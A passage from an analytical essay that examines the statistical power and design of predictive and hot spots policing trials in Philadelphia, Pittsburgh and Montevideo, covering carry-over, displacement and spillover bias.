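The simulation could not have shown any gain from a longer trial. To get 180 days of data, Taylor and Ratcliffe copied the first 90 days and added them to the end. Each district's average therefore stayed the same, along with any chance variation in it. In a real second period, some of that variation would have evened out. A longer trial would still have helped little in the treatment areas, where the clustering term outweighs the counts, but the simulation is not evidence for this.

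For the larger areas, the simulation instead overstates power. Taylor and Ratcliffe created the extra crimes by changing randomly chosen shifts from "no crime" to "crime", which spread the new crimes evenly over the districts. Real districts with more crime in three grids would tend to have more in the surrounding streets as well, so enlarging the areas would not remove the differences between districts. The simulation mostly removed them, which explains powers of over 0.99.

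The trial's treatment areas were about seven times as large as the grids. In the simulation, areas five times larger gave a power of 0.84 to detect a 35% fall. But the standard error for the treatment areas was 0.47, which gives a power of only about 0.23 for a fall of that size.

### What happens when the areas grow

Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge that their proposal assumes that crime rises in proportion to area and that one patrol car reduces crime by the same percentage however large its area is, but the trial's data contradict both assumptions.

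The software picks the cells with the most predicted crime first, so each additional cell should have less crime than the one before. The table compares the three area sizes for which the trial has data. The last column uses the count formula and ignores clustering.

| Area counted | Cells per district | Control crimes in 90 days | Fall in crime with marked cars | Control crimes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
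| Mission grids | 3 | 15 | 60% | 33 |
| Treatment area | about 21 | 68 | 31% | 140 |
| Whole district | about 300 | 489 | 4%, if the cars prevented crime only in the treatment area | 8,300 |

(The grid figures are shifts with a crime, which are nearly the same as crimes when crimes are this rare.)

The treatment area covered seven times as much land as the grids but had only about 4.5 times as many crimes. The measured effect was half as large there, so detecting it required about four times as many crimes. The trial therefore still had just under half the crimes it needed. Counting crimes across the whole district would have been far worse, because it would have added hundreds that the cars had no chance to prevent.

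There is a trade-off between the size of an area and the precision of the estimate. A rough test statistic for two counts is the difference between them divided by the square root of their sum, so a larger area increases the statistic only if the number of crimes prevented grows faster than the square root of the number of crimes counted. This can happen if patrols also deter crime in the surrounding streets, as many hot spots studies have found. If patrols instead push crime into those streets, enlarging the area reduces the measured effect but gives a fairer picture of what the patrols achieved.

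The largest areas in the thought experiment are the least realistic. Fifteen times three grids is 45 cells, about 15% of a typical district, and the formula assumes that a crime occurs in them on half of all control shifts. In the real control districts, a property crime occurred anywhere in the district on only about 61% of shifts. A smooth curve through the three counts in the table gives about 120 crimes in 45 cells over the phase, so a crime would occur there on fewer than a quarter of shifts.

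Enlarging the areas would probably shrink the effect too. At least half of the observed cars spent about three and a half hours a shift in their grids, or 70 minutes per grid. Spread over 45 cells, the same time is less than five minutes each. Taylor and Ratcliffe expected some dilution and calculated that, with areas 15 times larger, a 12% fall in crime would have been large enough to detect. That figure comes from the same simulation that spread the extra crimes evenly.

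Both methods also favour the trial by using one-sided tests, which look only for a fall in crime. A two-sided test needs about a quarter more crimes for the same power, and would have cut the formula's estimate of the power of the trial as run from 14% to about 8%. One-sided tests are defensible if researchers would treat a rise in crime like no change. In Philadelphia, though, violent crime was nominally higher under two of the three treatments, and a police department would want to know if patrols were making things worse.

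Larger areas also include more streets with little crime, so more residents come under extra police attention for less benefit. Taylor and Ratcliffe argue that researchers should weigh this against any gain in precision. Larger areas also lose much of the software's intended advantage, which is identifying the block officers should visit. Still, the areas need not be 500-foot squares. Taylor and Ratcliffe cite a study in which predictions for stretches of street did better than predictions for grid cells, and they suggest fitting the shape of the areas to the type of crime, with a string of blocks for burglaries and a cluster of corners for shootings.

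### What a significant result would have meant

The most doubtful assumption in the thought experiments is the 60% effect. Taylor and Ratcliffe describe it as the trial's minimum detectable effect, but it is the effect the trial observed for marked cars, which they chose because marked cars had done best of the three treatments. At one point they also attribute it to the grids and their immediate surroundings, for which the trial paper reports a fall of about 30%.

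Using an observed effect to calculate power is circular, because an estimate that is too large or too small by chance makes the trial look more or less powerful than it was. RAND also did this for its lower estimate in Shreveport. If the true fall in Philadelphia's grids was 31%, the formula method gives a power of about 8%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result when the patrols have no effect.

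A trial with low power is likely to be inconclusive, and the low power also makes any significant result less impressive, as Gelman, Skardhamar and Aaltonen (2017) explain in *Type M error might explain Weisburd's Paradox*. To be significant, an estimate has to be about two standard errors from zero. In a noisy trial that is a large effect, so only overestimates reach significance.

In Philadelphia, the control grids had 15 crimes, so the marked car grids would have needed five or fewer for a significant result, a fall of at least two-thirds. If the patrols prevented a fifth of the crime, any significant estimate would have been more than three times too large. In the treatment areas, with 68 control crimes, a significant result required a fall of 32%, even ignoring the differences between districts.

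Gelman and colleagues call a significant result that exaggerates the true effect a type M error, for magnitude, and one in the wrong direction a type S error, for sign. In their example, the true effect could not realistically exceed 2 percentage points and the standard error was 8.1 points, giving a power of about 6%. A significant estimate from such a study would be at least eight times the true effect and would have a 24% chance of having the wrong sign.

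Reviews of criminal justice experiments had found that larger studies seemed to have no more statistical power than smaller ones, although a larger sample should increase power. The reviewers had calculated power from the published effects. Gelman and colleagues argue that small studies publish exaggerated effects and therefore look more powerful than they are. They also found that 42 of the 63 experiments they could obtain from one review reported at least one significant effect, often alongside many nonsignificant ones.

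The same bias affects the two best-known positive results in predictive policing. In Los Angeles, the slope for the algorithm's patrols had a standard error of 4.27 crimes per 10,000 minutes, so it had to reach about 8.4, equivalent to a 6.3% fall in crime, to be significant. The published 7.4% is not far above that minimum. If the true effect was the 3.5% that the same regression gave for the analysts' boxes, any significant estimate would have been at least 1.8 times the true effect. The 35% fall in one Shreveport command also stood out because it was significant.

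The Philadelphia researchers avoided part of this bias by publishing a non-significant result with its full range of uncertainty, as Gelman and colleagues recommend. But using the 60% estimate to plan a future trial would bring the bias back. A department that planned for a 60% fall and got 20% would have another inconclusive trial.

### Designs that need fewer districts

The trial's main weakness was the difference between districts, and there are ways to reduce it without enlarging the patrol areas.

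One way to raise statistical power is to add districts. Taylor and Ratcliffe doubt that this is worth the trouble, because running a trial with one police department is already hard. In their simulation, though, adding districts raised power from 0.25 to 0.63, and this approach does not depend on any assumption about how crime or deterrence spreads. But with the trial's standard error, detecting a 31% fall in the treatment areas would take about 63 districts in each group, and Philadelphia has 22 in all.

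Another way to raise power is to match districts before random assignment. Weisburd and Gill (2014) argue in *Block Randomized Trials at Places* that this can overcome the limitations of trials with few places. Other criminologists had proposed leaving trials with fewer than 50 cases per group out of reviews. Philadelphia matched its districts in five blocks of four, but according to the simulation this raised the power only from 0.24 to 0.25. One reason may be that the blocks were based on income, race and the seriousness of past crime, and not on how much property crime usually occurred in the areas the software chose.

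Past crime is probably a better way to allow for the differences. If one treatment area had twice as much crime as another in the previous year, much of that gap will persist, and a model can subtract it. If the researchers had been able to remove every difference between districts, the smallest fall the trial could have detected in the treatment areas would have been about 43% instead of 73%, which is still larger than the 31% they observed.

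The adjustment adds noise of its own when the earlier period is short, because the earlier counts are noisy too. In Wheeler's example, treated and control areas average 20 crimes each before and during a trial, and the treated area needs about 15 fewer crimes than the comparison predicts for a significant result, even on a one-sided test. With 200 crimes in each, the fall still has to exceed 20%. A longer earlier period reduces this noise. The grids moved every day, but the researchers could have had the software produce grids for earlier months and counted the crimes in them. Taylor and Ratcliffe suggest running their simulation on such data before a trial starts to find out whether the trial has any chance of detecting an effect. *How long to conduct your experiment* describes a planning tool Wheeler built, a web page that plots how precise an estimate will be.

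Hot spots trials have an easier task because they can count crimes of every type, at all hours, on the worst streets in a city. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* reports a later trial that compared two kinds of police training in 40 hot spots in each of three American cities. The Tucson hot spots, each a single street segment, averaged 134 crimes in the year before the trial. The researchers calculated that they could detect an effect of 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. If these are standard deviations of yearly crime across hot spots, the effect is about 14 crimes in Tucson, or 11%.

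A simple comparison of 60 hot spots with 60 others could detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, so the calculation presumably relies on matching and past crime to remove most of the variation. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where hot spots averaged 17 crimes a year, the same 0.23 standard deviations would be a fall of about 20%.

This helps explain why many hot spots trials have found significant effects and the predictive policing trials mostly have not. Taylor and Ratcliffe add that some of the hot spots studies counted calls to the police, which are more common than serious crimes, and that some used larger areas or weaker designs. How large an effect looks also depends on how it is measured. *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (Braga and Weisburd, 2020) recalculated the effects of hot spots programmes as ratios of crime counts, because earlier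 reviews had reported small effects using a measure that divides by the standard deviation. Where places differ a lot, that measure can make a substantial percentage fall look small, but neither measure increases the number of crimes in a trial.

Taylor and Ratcliffe did not test a design in which each district is its own comparison. If all 20 districts had switched at random between shifts with a marked car and shifts without one, the lasting differences between districts would have cancelled out. At the control districts' rate, the treatment areas would have had about 136 property crimes on the shifts without a car, close to the 140 needed to detect a 31% fall. The trial could then have reached about 80% power in the same 90 days, with the same areas and the same number of dedicated car shifts.

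Such a design would share the carry-over problem of the Los Angeles trial, since property crime in Philadelphia's marked car districts seemed to be lower for at least eight hours after the cars left.

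## Pittsburgh: patrols of chronic and temporary hot spots of violent crime

Pittsburgh had already run a trial of a design that Taylor and Ratcliffe did not test, in which each area takes turns with and without patrols. For twelve months in the late 2010s, the city's police patrolled small areas that a forecast had flagged for serious violence, and every week they moved the patrols from one half of each police zone to the other. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in the patrolled hot spots than in the control hot spots, a statistically significant difference. The patrols probably prevented some violence, but the evidence looks weaker in the paper's crime counts than in its regressions.

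### Finding the two kinds of hot spot

The forecasts covered homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, the same four crimes as in Philadelphia's violent crime phase. To find chronic hot spots, the researchers averaged each cell's crimes over the previous twelve months and chose the cells with the highest averages.

Such an average responds slowly to sudden changes. In an invented example, one block had six robberies spread over the past year, and another had no violence until two shootings last week. The first block averages 0.5 crimes a month and the second 0.17, although the second may be more dangerous this week. To find blocks like the second, the researchers used a neural network, a program that learns from past data how to combine many inputs into a forecast. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*, the inputs were reports of crimes with victims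 and emergency calls. The model used no data on individuals or on the race or income of residents.

Fairness was another reason the researchers included temporary hot spots. Chronic hot spots change little from month to month, so patrolling only those would put the same residents under extra police attention all year. Adding temporary ones spread the patrols over more of the city.

Flare-ups usually die down whether or not the police come, so a control group is especially important for temporary hot spots. In Pittsburgh, the control hot spots came from the same forecast as the patrolled ones, so without the patrols, flare-ups in both groups should have faded at the same rate.

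### Two halves of a zone

Each week the forecast flagged cells in both halves of all six zones, and the flagged cells in the unpatrolled half served as controls. The halves regularly swapped roles, making this a crossover design.

The patrolled cells, each 500 feet on a side, covered about 0.5% of the city. Carnegie Mellon University reports about 20,000 patrols, and each treated hot spot received an average of 12.9 a week. Together, these figures imply roughly 30 treated hot spots in an average week, or five per zone. Hot spots were patrolled for an average of 35.5 minutes a day, which works out to about 19 minutes per patrol. Uniformed officers did the patrols between other duties.

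Patrol length may matter less than police departments assume. Vandeviver and colleagues found in *Short infrequent police stops maximize crime-free time at street segments* (2025) that streets went longest without a crime after visits of 6 to 15 minutes made once every 24 hours. But this is an association, and officers may choose to make short visits to streets that are already quiet.

### What the swap gains

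Lasting differences between places caused most of the uncertainty in Philadelphia's property crime result, and a crossover cancels them out. A half-zone with more bars than the other, for example, has them in both patrolled and unpatrolled weeks.

If Pittsburgh's twelve half-zones differed from one another as much as Philadelphia's districts did, and police had patrolled the same six all year, the trial would have had 80% power to detect only falls in crime of about 70% or more, given the number of crimes in the trial. If the weekly swap removes all lasting differences between the half-zones, only random variation in the crime counts remains, and the smallest detectable fall is about 37%.

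The argument applies less well to temporary hot spots. A chronic hot spot stays on the list for months, so it appears under both conditions. A block that is a hot spot for only a week or two may appear under just one, so the trial compares it with other blocks that were hot spots at other times. Some of the chance variation between places therefore remains.

A strict weekly swap also leaves little to randomise, because a lottery can decide only which half of each zone is patrolled first. With six zones, there are 64 possible starting orders. Anything that recurs every two weeks, such as a payday that fills the bars, would always coincide with patrols in the same half. The effect would partly cancel out if different halves started first in different zones, but randomising the order of the weeks would be safer. The guidelines in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* call for research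 papers to state the number and length of the periods, how many units followed each sequence, and any gaps between periods.

### 95 crimes against 71

Over the year, the control hot spots had 95 serious violent crimes and the patrolled ones had 71. The table splits these crimes by type of hot spot. The intervals and the last column are calculated from the counts, assuming that crimes occur independently.

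| Hot spots | Control | Patrolled | Fall in crime | 95% interval | Chance of a split this uneven if patrols did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 80 | 61 | 24% | 45% fall to 6% rise | 13% |
| Temporary | 15 | 10 | 33% | 70% fall to 48% rise | 42% |
| All | 95 | 71 | 25% | 45% fall to 2% rise | 7% |

None of the three results is statistically significant at the 5% level. The temporary hot spots had the larger percentage fall, but that was a fall of five crimes, and 25 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly about 40% of the time. The chronic hot spots accounted for 19 of the 24 fewer crimes.

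The standard deviations that Fitzpatrick and colleagues publish imply a standard error of about 0.007 for the difference in average crime between patrolled and control hot spots, but the confidence interval from one of their regressions implies about 0.002. A regression can reduce the standard error by accounting for predictable variation, such as the difference between a violent block and a quiet one. To reduce it this much, though, the regression would have to explain more than 90% of the variation in crime across hot spots and weeks. That is hardly possible when most hot spots have no violent crime in most weeks and whether a robbery happens in a given week is largely luck, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

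There are still good reasons to think the patrols helped. Earlier hot spots trials would lead us to expect a fall, and a similar trial in England found one of about the same size. In that trial, described in *Fifteen Minutes per Day Keeps the Violence Away* (Bland, Leggetter and colleagues, 2021), police in Bedfordshire randomly chose seven of 21 high-crime areas each day for a 15-minute foot patrol. Over 90 days, the areas averaged 0.11 reports of violence and robbery on patrol days, about 27% fewer than the 0.15 on other days.

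The Bedfordshire areas were far larger than Pittsburgh's cells, and the Bedfordshire paper overstates its precision in places. It reports a statistically significant difference in the share of days with any violent crime, 9.5% against 11.0%, but with 630 patrol days and 1,260 control days, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

The effect may also be much smaller in routine use. In *Evaluation report on Grip and bespoke-funded hot spot policing*, Jeffery, Bloom and colleagues (2024) estimated that violence and robbery in the hot spots of about twenty police forces in England and Wales were 7% lower on patrolled days than on unpatrolled ones. The Pittsburgh trial had 95 crimes in its control hot spots, so it would have needed a fall of about 27% for a significant result on the raw counts. If the true effect was 7%, any significant estimate would have been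 about four times too large.

### How long a patrol keeps working

As in Los Angeles, carry-over from one period to the next could bias the comparison. Fitzpatrick and colleagues argue that this was not a problem because deterrence lasts only one or two hours after officers leave. If so, almost no deterrence would carry over from a Sunday patrol into a control week that starts on Monday.

The evidence on how long deterrence lasts after a patrol is mixed. Bland and colleagues cite the criminologist Christopher Koper's finding that a visit of 10 to 15 minutes reduced crime for about 30 minutes afterwards. *Testing hot spots police patrols against no treatment controls* reports a trial on London Underground platforms in which patrols reduced calls to the police by 21%, and 97% of the reduction came while no officers were present. That result shows that deterrence outlasts a visit, but the effect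 could still fade within hours.

A trial in Perth, Australia, suggests a much longer effect. Barnes, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, randomly reassigned 15 hot spots to patrol or no patrol every day for 248 days, leaving gaps of up to 20 days without a patrol. Deterrence seemed to last four full days. After that, offences rose to 66% above the level on patrol days. Bland and colleagues did not find the same pattern in Bedfordshire, where violence was already back at its usual level on the first day without a patrol.

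If Perth's four days applied in Pittsburgh, the previous week's patrols would have had their full effect on four of the seven days in each control week. The measured fall of 25% would then correspond to a true fall of about 44%.

Carry-over can also make patrols look more effective than they are. Suppose the patrols prevented nothing, but led offenders to delay 12 attacks until the officers had moved on. Without patrols, the 166 crimes would have divided evenly, with 83 in patrolled weeks and 83 in control weeks. Moving 12 from patrolled weeks to control weeks gives 71 and 95, the trial's result. Robbers may well wait a few days, but such delays are less likely for fights outside bars.

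The usual remedy is to discard outcomes from a "burn-in" period after each switch, which removes much of the bias. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) is a statistical study of designs that repeatedly turn a treatment on and off. In its model, the error of a simple on-off comparison shrinks at best with the cube root of the experiment's length, instead of the usual square root. Running the experiment eight times as long would therefore at best halve the error, instead of cutting it by almost two-thirds.

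In Pittsburgh, dropping the first four days of each week as burn-in would leave only about 41 of the 95 control crimes, far too few to detect a plausible effect. Longer periods would lose less data, since a four-day burn-in takes 57% of a week but only 14% of a four-week period. But the trial would then have had about 13 periods instead of 52, so a summer gang dispute in one half of a zone would have been less likely to even out between treatment and control.

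Bland and colleagues found that violence in Bedfordshire was 38% lower on the third consecutive day of patrols than on the first. The difference was not statistically significant, but it could mean that deterrence builds up. If so, the first days of each patrol week in Pittsburgh achieved less than a permanent programme would. The benefit of a permanent programme could also wear off. In *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*, Sorg, Haberman and colleagues re-examined an earlier trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia and found that the deterrent effect decayed over its 22 weeks.

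### Where the crime could have gone

Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested for displacement by looking at crime in the areas next to the hot spots. They found no sign that patrols had pushed violence there. If anything, crime in those areas fell too, but the drop was only weakly significant.

This is evidence against displacement to the next block, but offenders may go further. The control hot spots were in the other half of the same zone, and by design they were among the likeliest places in the city for a robbery. Any attack that moved from a patrolled hot spot to a control one would count twice in the patrols' favour, as a crime prevented and as an extra control crime. Twelve such moves over the year would be enough to produce the whole result. No one has shown that this happened, and violence tied to a particular bar or dispute may not move easily. But a test of adjacent cells cannot rule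 it out, and neither can a count across whole zones, because a dozen crimes would be too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Foot patrol, car patrol and thirty comparisons

Fitzpatrick and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in crime for foot patrols but not for car patrols. This fits the idea that an officer on foot is more visible and talks to more people. In Philadelphia, by contrast, marked cars had the best result of the three treatments.

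As with the two slopes in Los Angeles, this does not establish that one type of patrol works better than the other, and the trial had few crimes for testing the difference directly. If the 166 crimes were split evenly between the foot and car comparisons, and car patrols had no effect, foot patrols would have had to cut violence by about 46% for the difference to be significant. Unless the type of patrol was assigned at random, officers may also have walked in compact shopping streets and driven where the hot spots were hard to cover on foot, and patrols may affect crime differently in the two settings.

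The foot patrol result is also one of about 30 estimates of the effect of patrols in the paper's main tables, some of them repeated, for different kinds of hot spot, patrol, crime and victim. Another is a fall of about 40% in the number of African American victims. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. If patrols had no effect and all 30 estimates were independent, we would expect one or two to be significant by chance, and the probability of at least one would be 79%. The estimates overlap heavily, so the true probability is lower, but working out how much lower would require reanalysing the data.

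The overall 25% fall is least affected by this problem because the trial was designed to measure the overall effect, but it is based on a small number of crimes. The findings for foot patrol, temporary hot spots and particular groups of victims have both problems, and are better treated as ideas to test in another trial.

### Did the forecast or the patrol do the work?

Because the forecast chose the control hot spots too, the trial cannot measure what the forecast added to the patrols.

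The breakdown by type of hot spot gives some indirect evidence. About four-fifths of the apparent benefit came from chronic hot spots, which an analyst could have identified in a spreadsheet from twelve-month averages. The neural network was used to select the temporary hot spots, where the difference was five crimes in a year.

The temporary hot spots also had a floor effect, since those without the extra patrols had only 15 serious violent crimes all year. Violence is hard to predict on a block with no history of it, so the low count does not mean the forecasts were bad, but it limits how much patrols based on them can reduce crime across the city.

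A direct test would send the same patrols to the temporary hot spots that the network selects and to the next-ranked chronic hot spots that did not make the list. A larger fall in crime in the temporary hot spots would justify using the forecast. The crime counts in Pittsburgh suggest that such a trial would need several cities or many years. The fairness case for temporary hot spots does not depend on that result, because sending some patrols away from chronic hot spots spreads the burden of policing even if it prevents no more crime.

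If the estimate of 24 prevented crimes is right, officers prevented one serious violent crime for every 830 or so patrols, which took about 270 hours. That is a reasonable use of their time if they would otherwise have been driving around between calls, because serious violence does so much harm to its victims. Officers made only four arrests during the 20,000 patrols, so the patrols did not prevent crime by locking people up.

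### The end of the programme

The project ended in December 2019, and Carnegie Mellon University stopped sharing its data with the police. In June 2020, Mayor Bill Peduto wrote that hot spots might benefit from a social worker or an outreach team instead of traditional policing. Route Fifty's *One City Rejected a Policing Algorithm* (2020) reports that Peduto had no plans to restart the programme and shared concerns that predictive policing could worsen racial inequities. The university's 34% drop in serious violent crime, which the article attributes to the hot spots in general, applies only to the temporary ones and is based on a difference between 15 crimes and 10.

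## Montevideo: imported software against local analysts

The Pittsburgh trial tested the forecast and the patrols together. In 2015, police in Montevideo, Uruguay, ran two experiments that came closer to separating their effects. In the first, a lottery assigned PredPol to half of the city's precincts and maps drawn by the department's own analysts to the other half. In the second, every patrol went to PredPol boxes, and a lottery decided which officers went. Results published in 2023 showed no significant difference between PredPol and the analysts' maps, but a specially trained unit appeared to do better than ordinary officers.

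*Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing*, a summary by the governance research network EGAP, reports that only four of the 65 studies in a recent meta-analysis of hot spots policing took place in the Global South.

### A new team of analysts

Until the early 2010s, Montevideo's police made little use of crime maps in deciding where to patrol. According to *¿Cómo evitar el delito urbano?*, a book by the Inter-American Development Bank and Uruguay's Ministry of the Interior (2018), patrols went where influential residents wanted them, and some officers took illegal payments to guard particular premises. In 2013 the police set up a unit of crime analysts, and academics from Cambridge, London and New York came to train officers in mapping and hot spots policing. The ministry licensed PredPol near the end of that year, according to the Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms.

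The analysts who represented the status quo in the trial were therefore almost as new as the software, and they were unusually well trained. A city without such a unit could not assume that its own staff would do as well.

Jaitman and Galiani, the economists who evaluated both experiments, described the reforms on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog. The bank had an interest in the reforms' success because it had financed part of them, but it had no stake in PredPol, unlike most of the Los Angeles researchers.

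### Ten boxes a shift or one map a month

Montevideo has 25 precincts. An Interior Ministry presentation, CAF's *Patrullaje inteligente basado en evidencia* (2015), lists 14 precincts for PredPol and 12 for the analysts, including Precinct 11 in both groups. The ministry's book gives 13 PredPol precincts, so Precinct 11 probably belonged to the analysts. The split was in place by early 2015, and the ministry presented its first results that October.

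PredPol flagged ten boxes in each precinct and redrew them every eight hours. Once a month, the analysts outlined the zones with the most recorded crime, marking as many "critical areas" as they thought necessary. Under both methods, patrol cars were supposed to rotate between the marked places, spending 10 to 15 minutes at each.

The ministry reported "predictive parity", meaning that the software and the critical areas forecast about equally well. Its book lists two weaknesses of the critical areas: they could be weeks out of date, and an outlined zone is a less precise target than a small box. But the software's frequent updates may have mattered less than expected, since most of PredPol's boxes in Southwest Los Angeles had not moved after a month. Robbery in Montevideo was also concentrated enough that any competent map would find much of it. Half of the city's robberies after 2013 occurred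 on 3.6% of its blocks, according to a second post on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog. The two methods probably flagged many of the same places, though nobody has published a figure for the overlap.

### No detectable difference between the maps

The evaluators found no statistically significant difference in crime between precincts that used the software and those that used analysts. They concluded that the analysts were more cost-effective, and that police forces in developing countries need to understand local context before spending limited money on new technology.

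The trial could have missed a modest difference. The evaluators calculated that it had 80% power to detect a difference of 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations in the crime rate, which they describe as an intermediate effect. This calculation used a 10% significance threshold instead of the usual 5%.

The arithmetic used for Philadelphia gives a rough estimate of the smallest percentage fall in crime that the trial could reliably detect. Whole precincts record so many crimes that random variation in the counts matters little, and most of the uncertainty comes from differences between precincts. If precincts' crime levels still differ by about 25% after adjusting for past crime, the smallest detectable fall in a comparison of 13 precincts with 12 is about 24%. To detect a 10% fall, the remaining differences would have to be only about 9%. Montevideo's precincts are not that similar. In 2012, Precinct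 25 had nearly twice as many robberies per census segment (a small census area) as the rest of the city.

The true difference between the maps was probably much smaller than 24%. In Los Angeles, the regression implied that PredPol's advantage over the analysts was about 4 percentage points. In Montevideo, a separate evaluation in the ministry's book compared the worst-hit parts of the city with two nearby towns, Toledo and Las Piedras, between 2013 and 2015. The police reforms as a whole were associated with 1 to 3% fewer robberies. The comparison was not randomised, and robbery in the two towns had followed a different trend beforehand. But if new patrol units, better training and both kinds of map together reduced robberies by roughly that much, the choice between the maps could hardly have made a 10% difference.

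Precinct 25 was on the PredPol list, but the ministry also used it to try out new methods, with foot patrols and extra officers from a tactical unit. If the evaluators included it in the comparison, the extra policing would have made the software look slightly better than it was.

The conclusion about cost is sounder than the conclusion about crime. A department that already has trained analysts needs evidence that paid software does better than they do, and the trial provided none. The case against buying the software is weaker for a department that would have to build an analysis unit from nothing, because Uruguay built its own over several years with a good deal of foreign expertise.

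The Eticas Foundation raises another problem. Outsiders could not check PredPol's forecasts for bias, because the ministry classified the crime data it gave the company and the algorithm was a trade secret. The analysts' maps used the same kind of crime reports and could have had the same bias, but the police could at least have explained how the maps were drawn.

### Whether officers went where the map sent them

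To get officers to follow the maps, the ministry tracked the locations of their cars and radios, used a program to compare these with the assigned places, and paid a bonus to officers who met their patrol targets. Jaitman and Galiani reported that in one experiment, officers spent on average four times as long in the assigned places as in the rest of their patrol area.

Police presence still fell short of the plan, and the CAF presentation mentions "serious difficulties" in delivering it. A car that did nothing else during an eight-hour shift could spend at most 48 minutes in each of ten boxes, before counting the driving between them, and the cars also had to answer emergency calls. If officers in both groups of precincts often failed to reach the marked places, the trial had even less chance of finding a difference between the maps.

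The same presentation reports that crime fell significantly when officers met their patrol targets. But the trial did not randomise whether they met them, and officers could have found it easier to do so on quiet shifts, as in Los Angeles. The second experiment was a better test because it assigned patrols at random.

### The same boxes, different officers

The second experiment ran in Precinct 25, one of the city's poorer areas, in June and July 2015. PredPol flagged ten boxes for each shift, and a random draw picked five for priority. A specially trained force, apparently the Tactical Reserve Group that had been reinforcing the precinct that year, patrolled the priority boxes. They were compared with officers who lacked this training.

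The unit of randomisation was one box during one shift. The evaluators calculated that the experiment could detect an effect of 0.125 standard deviations, which implies about 1,600 units. Ten boxes and three shifts a day would produce that many in 53 days.

The specially trained officers spent 20% more time in their assigned places. There were 30% fewer robberies with them than with the comparison officers, but only during the shifts with the most crime. Crime also appeared to fall in adjacent areas.

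An effect limited to busy shifts is plausible, because quiet shifts have little crime to reduce, but analysing shifts separately increases the number of comparisons and so the chance of a false positive.

The experiment's ability to detect an effect depends more on the number of robberies than on the number of box-shifts. The evaluators calculated that for two of the three shifts alone, presumably the busy ones, it could detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, which they describe as small but which is probably large in percentage terms. If each box had 40 robberies a year, all in the busy shifts, the average would be 0.055 robberies per box per busy shift, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 if robberies occur independently. (The city later treated a street segment with 15 a year as a serious hot spot.) An effect of 0.15 standard deviations would then be 0.035 robberies, a fall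 of nearly two-thirds.

On the same assumption, the comparison boxes would have had about 29 robberies during the experiment, and a 30% fall would mean nine fewer in the other boxes. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. The evidence is stronger if the boxes had many more robberies than this, but they would need several times as many for a 30% fall to be easy to detect.

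Spillover could bias the estimate in either direction. The comparison boxes were in the same precinct, sometimes perhaps a few streets away, and the same box could have the special unit in the morning and ordinary officers in the afternoon. The evaluators acknowledge that a trial over a wider area could have used a design less prone to spillover, but the government had only one precinct to work with.

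A post on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog gives some reason to take displacement seriously. Half of Montevideo's robberies occurred on 2% of its blocks between 2006 and 2012, and on 3.6% of blocks in a later period. The post says this spread is consistent with offenders responding to targeted patrols, but that too many things changed at once to identify the cause.

### The map or the officers?

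The first experiment varied where officers patrolled, and the second varied which officers did the patrolling. Taken at face value, the results suggest that Montevideo had more to gain from better patrols than from better forecasts. If the police had run only the first experiment, they might have concluded that targeted patrols were not worth improving. If they had run only the second, they might have credited PredPol because the successful patrols were in its boxes, although the special unit might have done just as well in the areas chosen by analysts.

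The two results are hard to compare directly. The first experiment assigned 25 precincts and compared two groups that both had targeted patrols. The second assigned hundreds of box-shifts and measured effects in and around the boxes, so it was more likely to detect a benefit of the same size.

The second experiment also cannot show that the training caused the fall in robberies. The special unit may have had more motivated officers or closer supervision, and it spent more time in the boxes. A 20% increase in patrol time seems a small change to cause a 30% fall in robberies, so what the officers did there may have mattered more than how long they stayed, or the estimate may be too high.

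A design that combined the two would have been more informative. Some precincts would have had the special unit with PredPol's boxes, others the special unit with the analysts' areas, and others ordinary officers with one map or the other. This would have tested whether a good forecast is more useful when well-prepared officers act on it, which is the most plausible remaining argument that the first experiment undervalued the software. However, it would have needed many more precincts than Montevideo has.

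### What the police kept

The ministry learned mainly from how hard it had been to deliver the patrols. The CAF presentation recommended a dedicated patrol force that worked full time, earned extra pay and was constantly monitored. In April 2016 the police launched one, the Programa de Alta Dedicación Operativa (PADO, roughly "high-commitment patrol programme"). The Inter-American Development Bank's *Montevideo Hot Spots Policing Program* describes it as covering 120 street segments grouped into 28 circuits. Officers who volunteered for the programme patrolled them, many on foot, mostly in the afternoon and evening, when robberies peaked.

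PADO chose its segments from the police's own crime records. According to the ministry's book, segment maps had become its standard method by 2018, because they located crime more precisely than the critical areas or a grid and were easier for officers to use.

In PADO's first year, robberies on its segments during patrol hours fell from 1,944 to 810, or 58%. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the police had chosen the segments for their high robbery counts. An evaluation that compared PADO's areas with control areas estimated a fall of 23%, with no significant displacement.

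Cabrera, Cid and Veneri (2022), in *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*, followed the programme for three years and found the largest effect in the first year, none in 2017 and a smaller one in 2018. Uruguay made major changes to its criminal policy in 2017, which may partly explain the lack of effect that year. They link the weaker results in 2018 to "program fatigue", and police presence also improved less than it had at first. In the second experiment, the special unit had to keep up its extra effort for only two months.

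## Bogotá and Medellín: how spillover biases the estimate

In Montevideo's second experiment, an unknown number of robberies may have moved from the special unit's boxes to comparison boxes nearby. Measuring how much crime moves requires thousands of streets, and none of the software trials had that many. Two experiments in Colombia did, one in Medellín in 2015 and a larger one in Bogotá in 2016.

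Both experiments tested hot spots policing rather than forecasting software, by randomly assigning extra patrols to some high-crime streets. They matter here because patrols in a prediction box can push crime onto nearby streets just as easily as patrols in a hot spot.

### Three times the true benefit

Suppose a city has 200 hot spots that would each have five crimes during a trial. The city randomly chooses 100 of them for extra patrols, and each of those has one fewer crime. Each control hot spot is near a treated one and gains an average of half a crime because some thieves move there. The treated hot spots now average 4 crimes and the controls 5.5, so a simple comparison gives a benefit of 1.5 crimes per treated hot spot, or 150 in all. The treated hot spots lost 100 crimes and the controls gained 50, so the true benefit to the city is 50 crimes, a third of that estimate.

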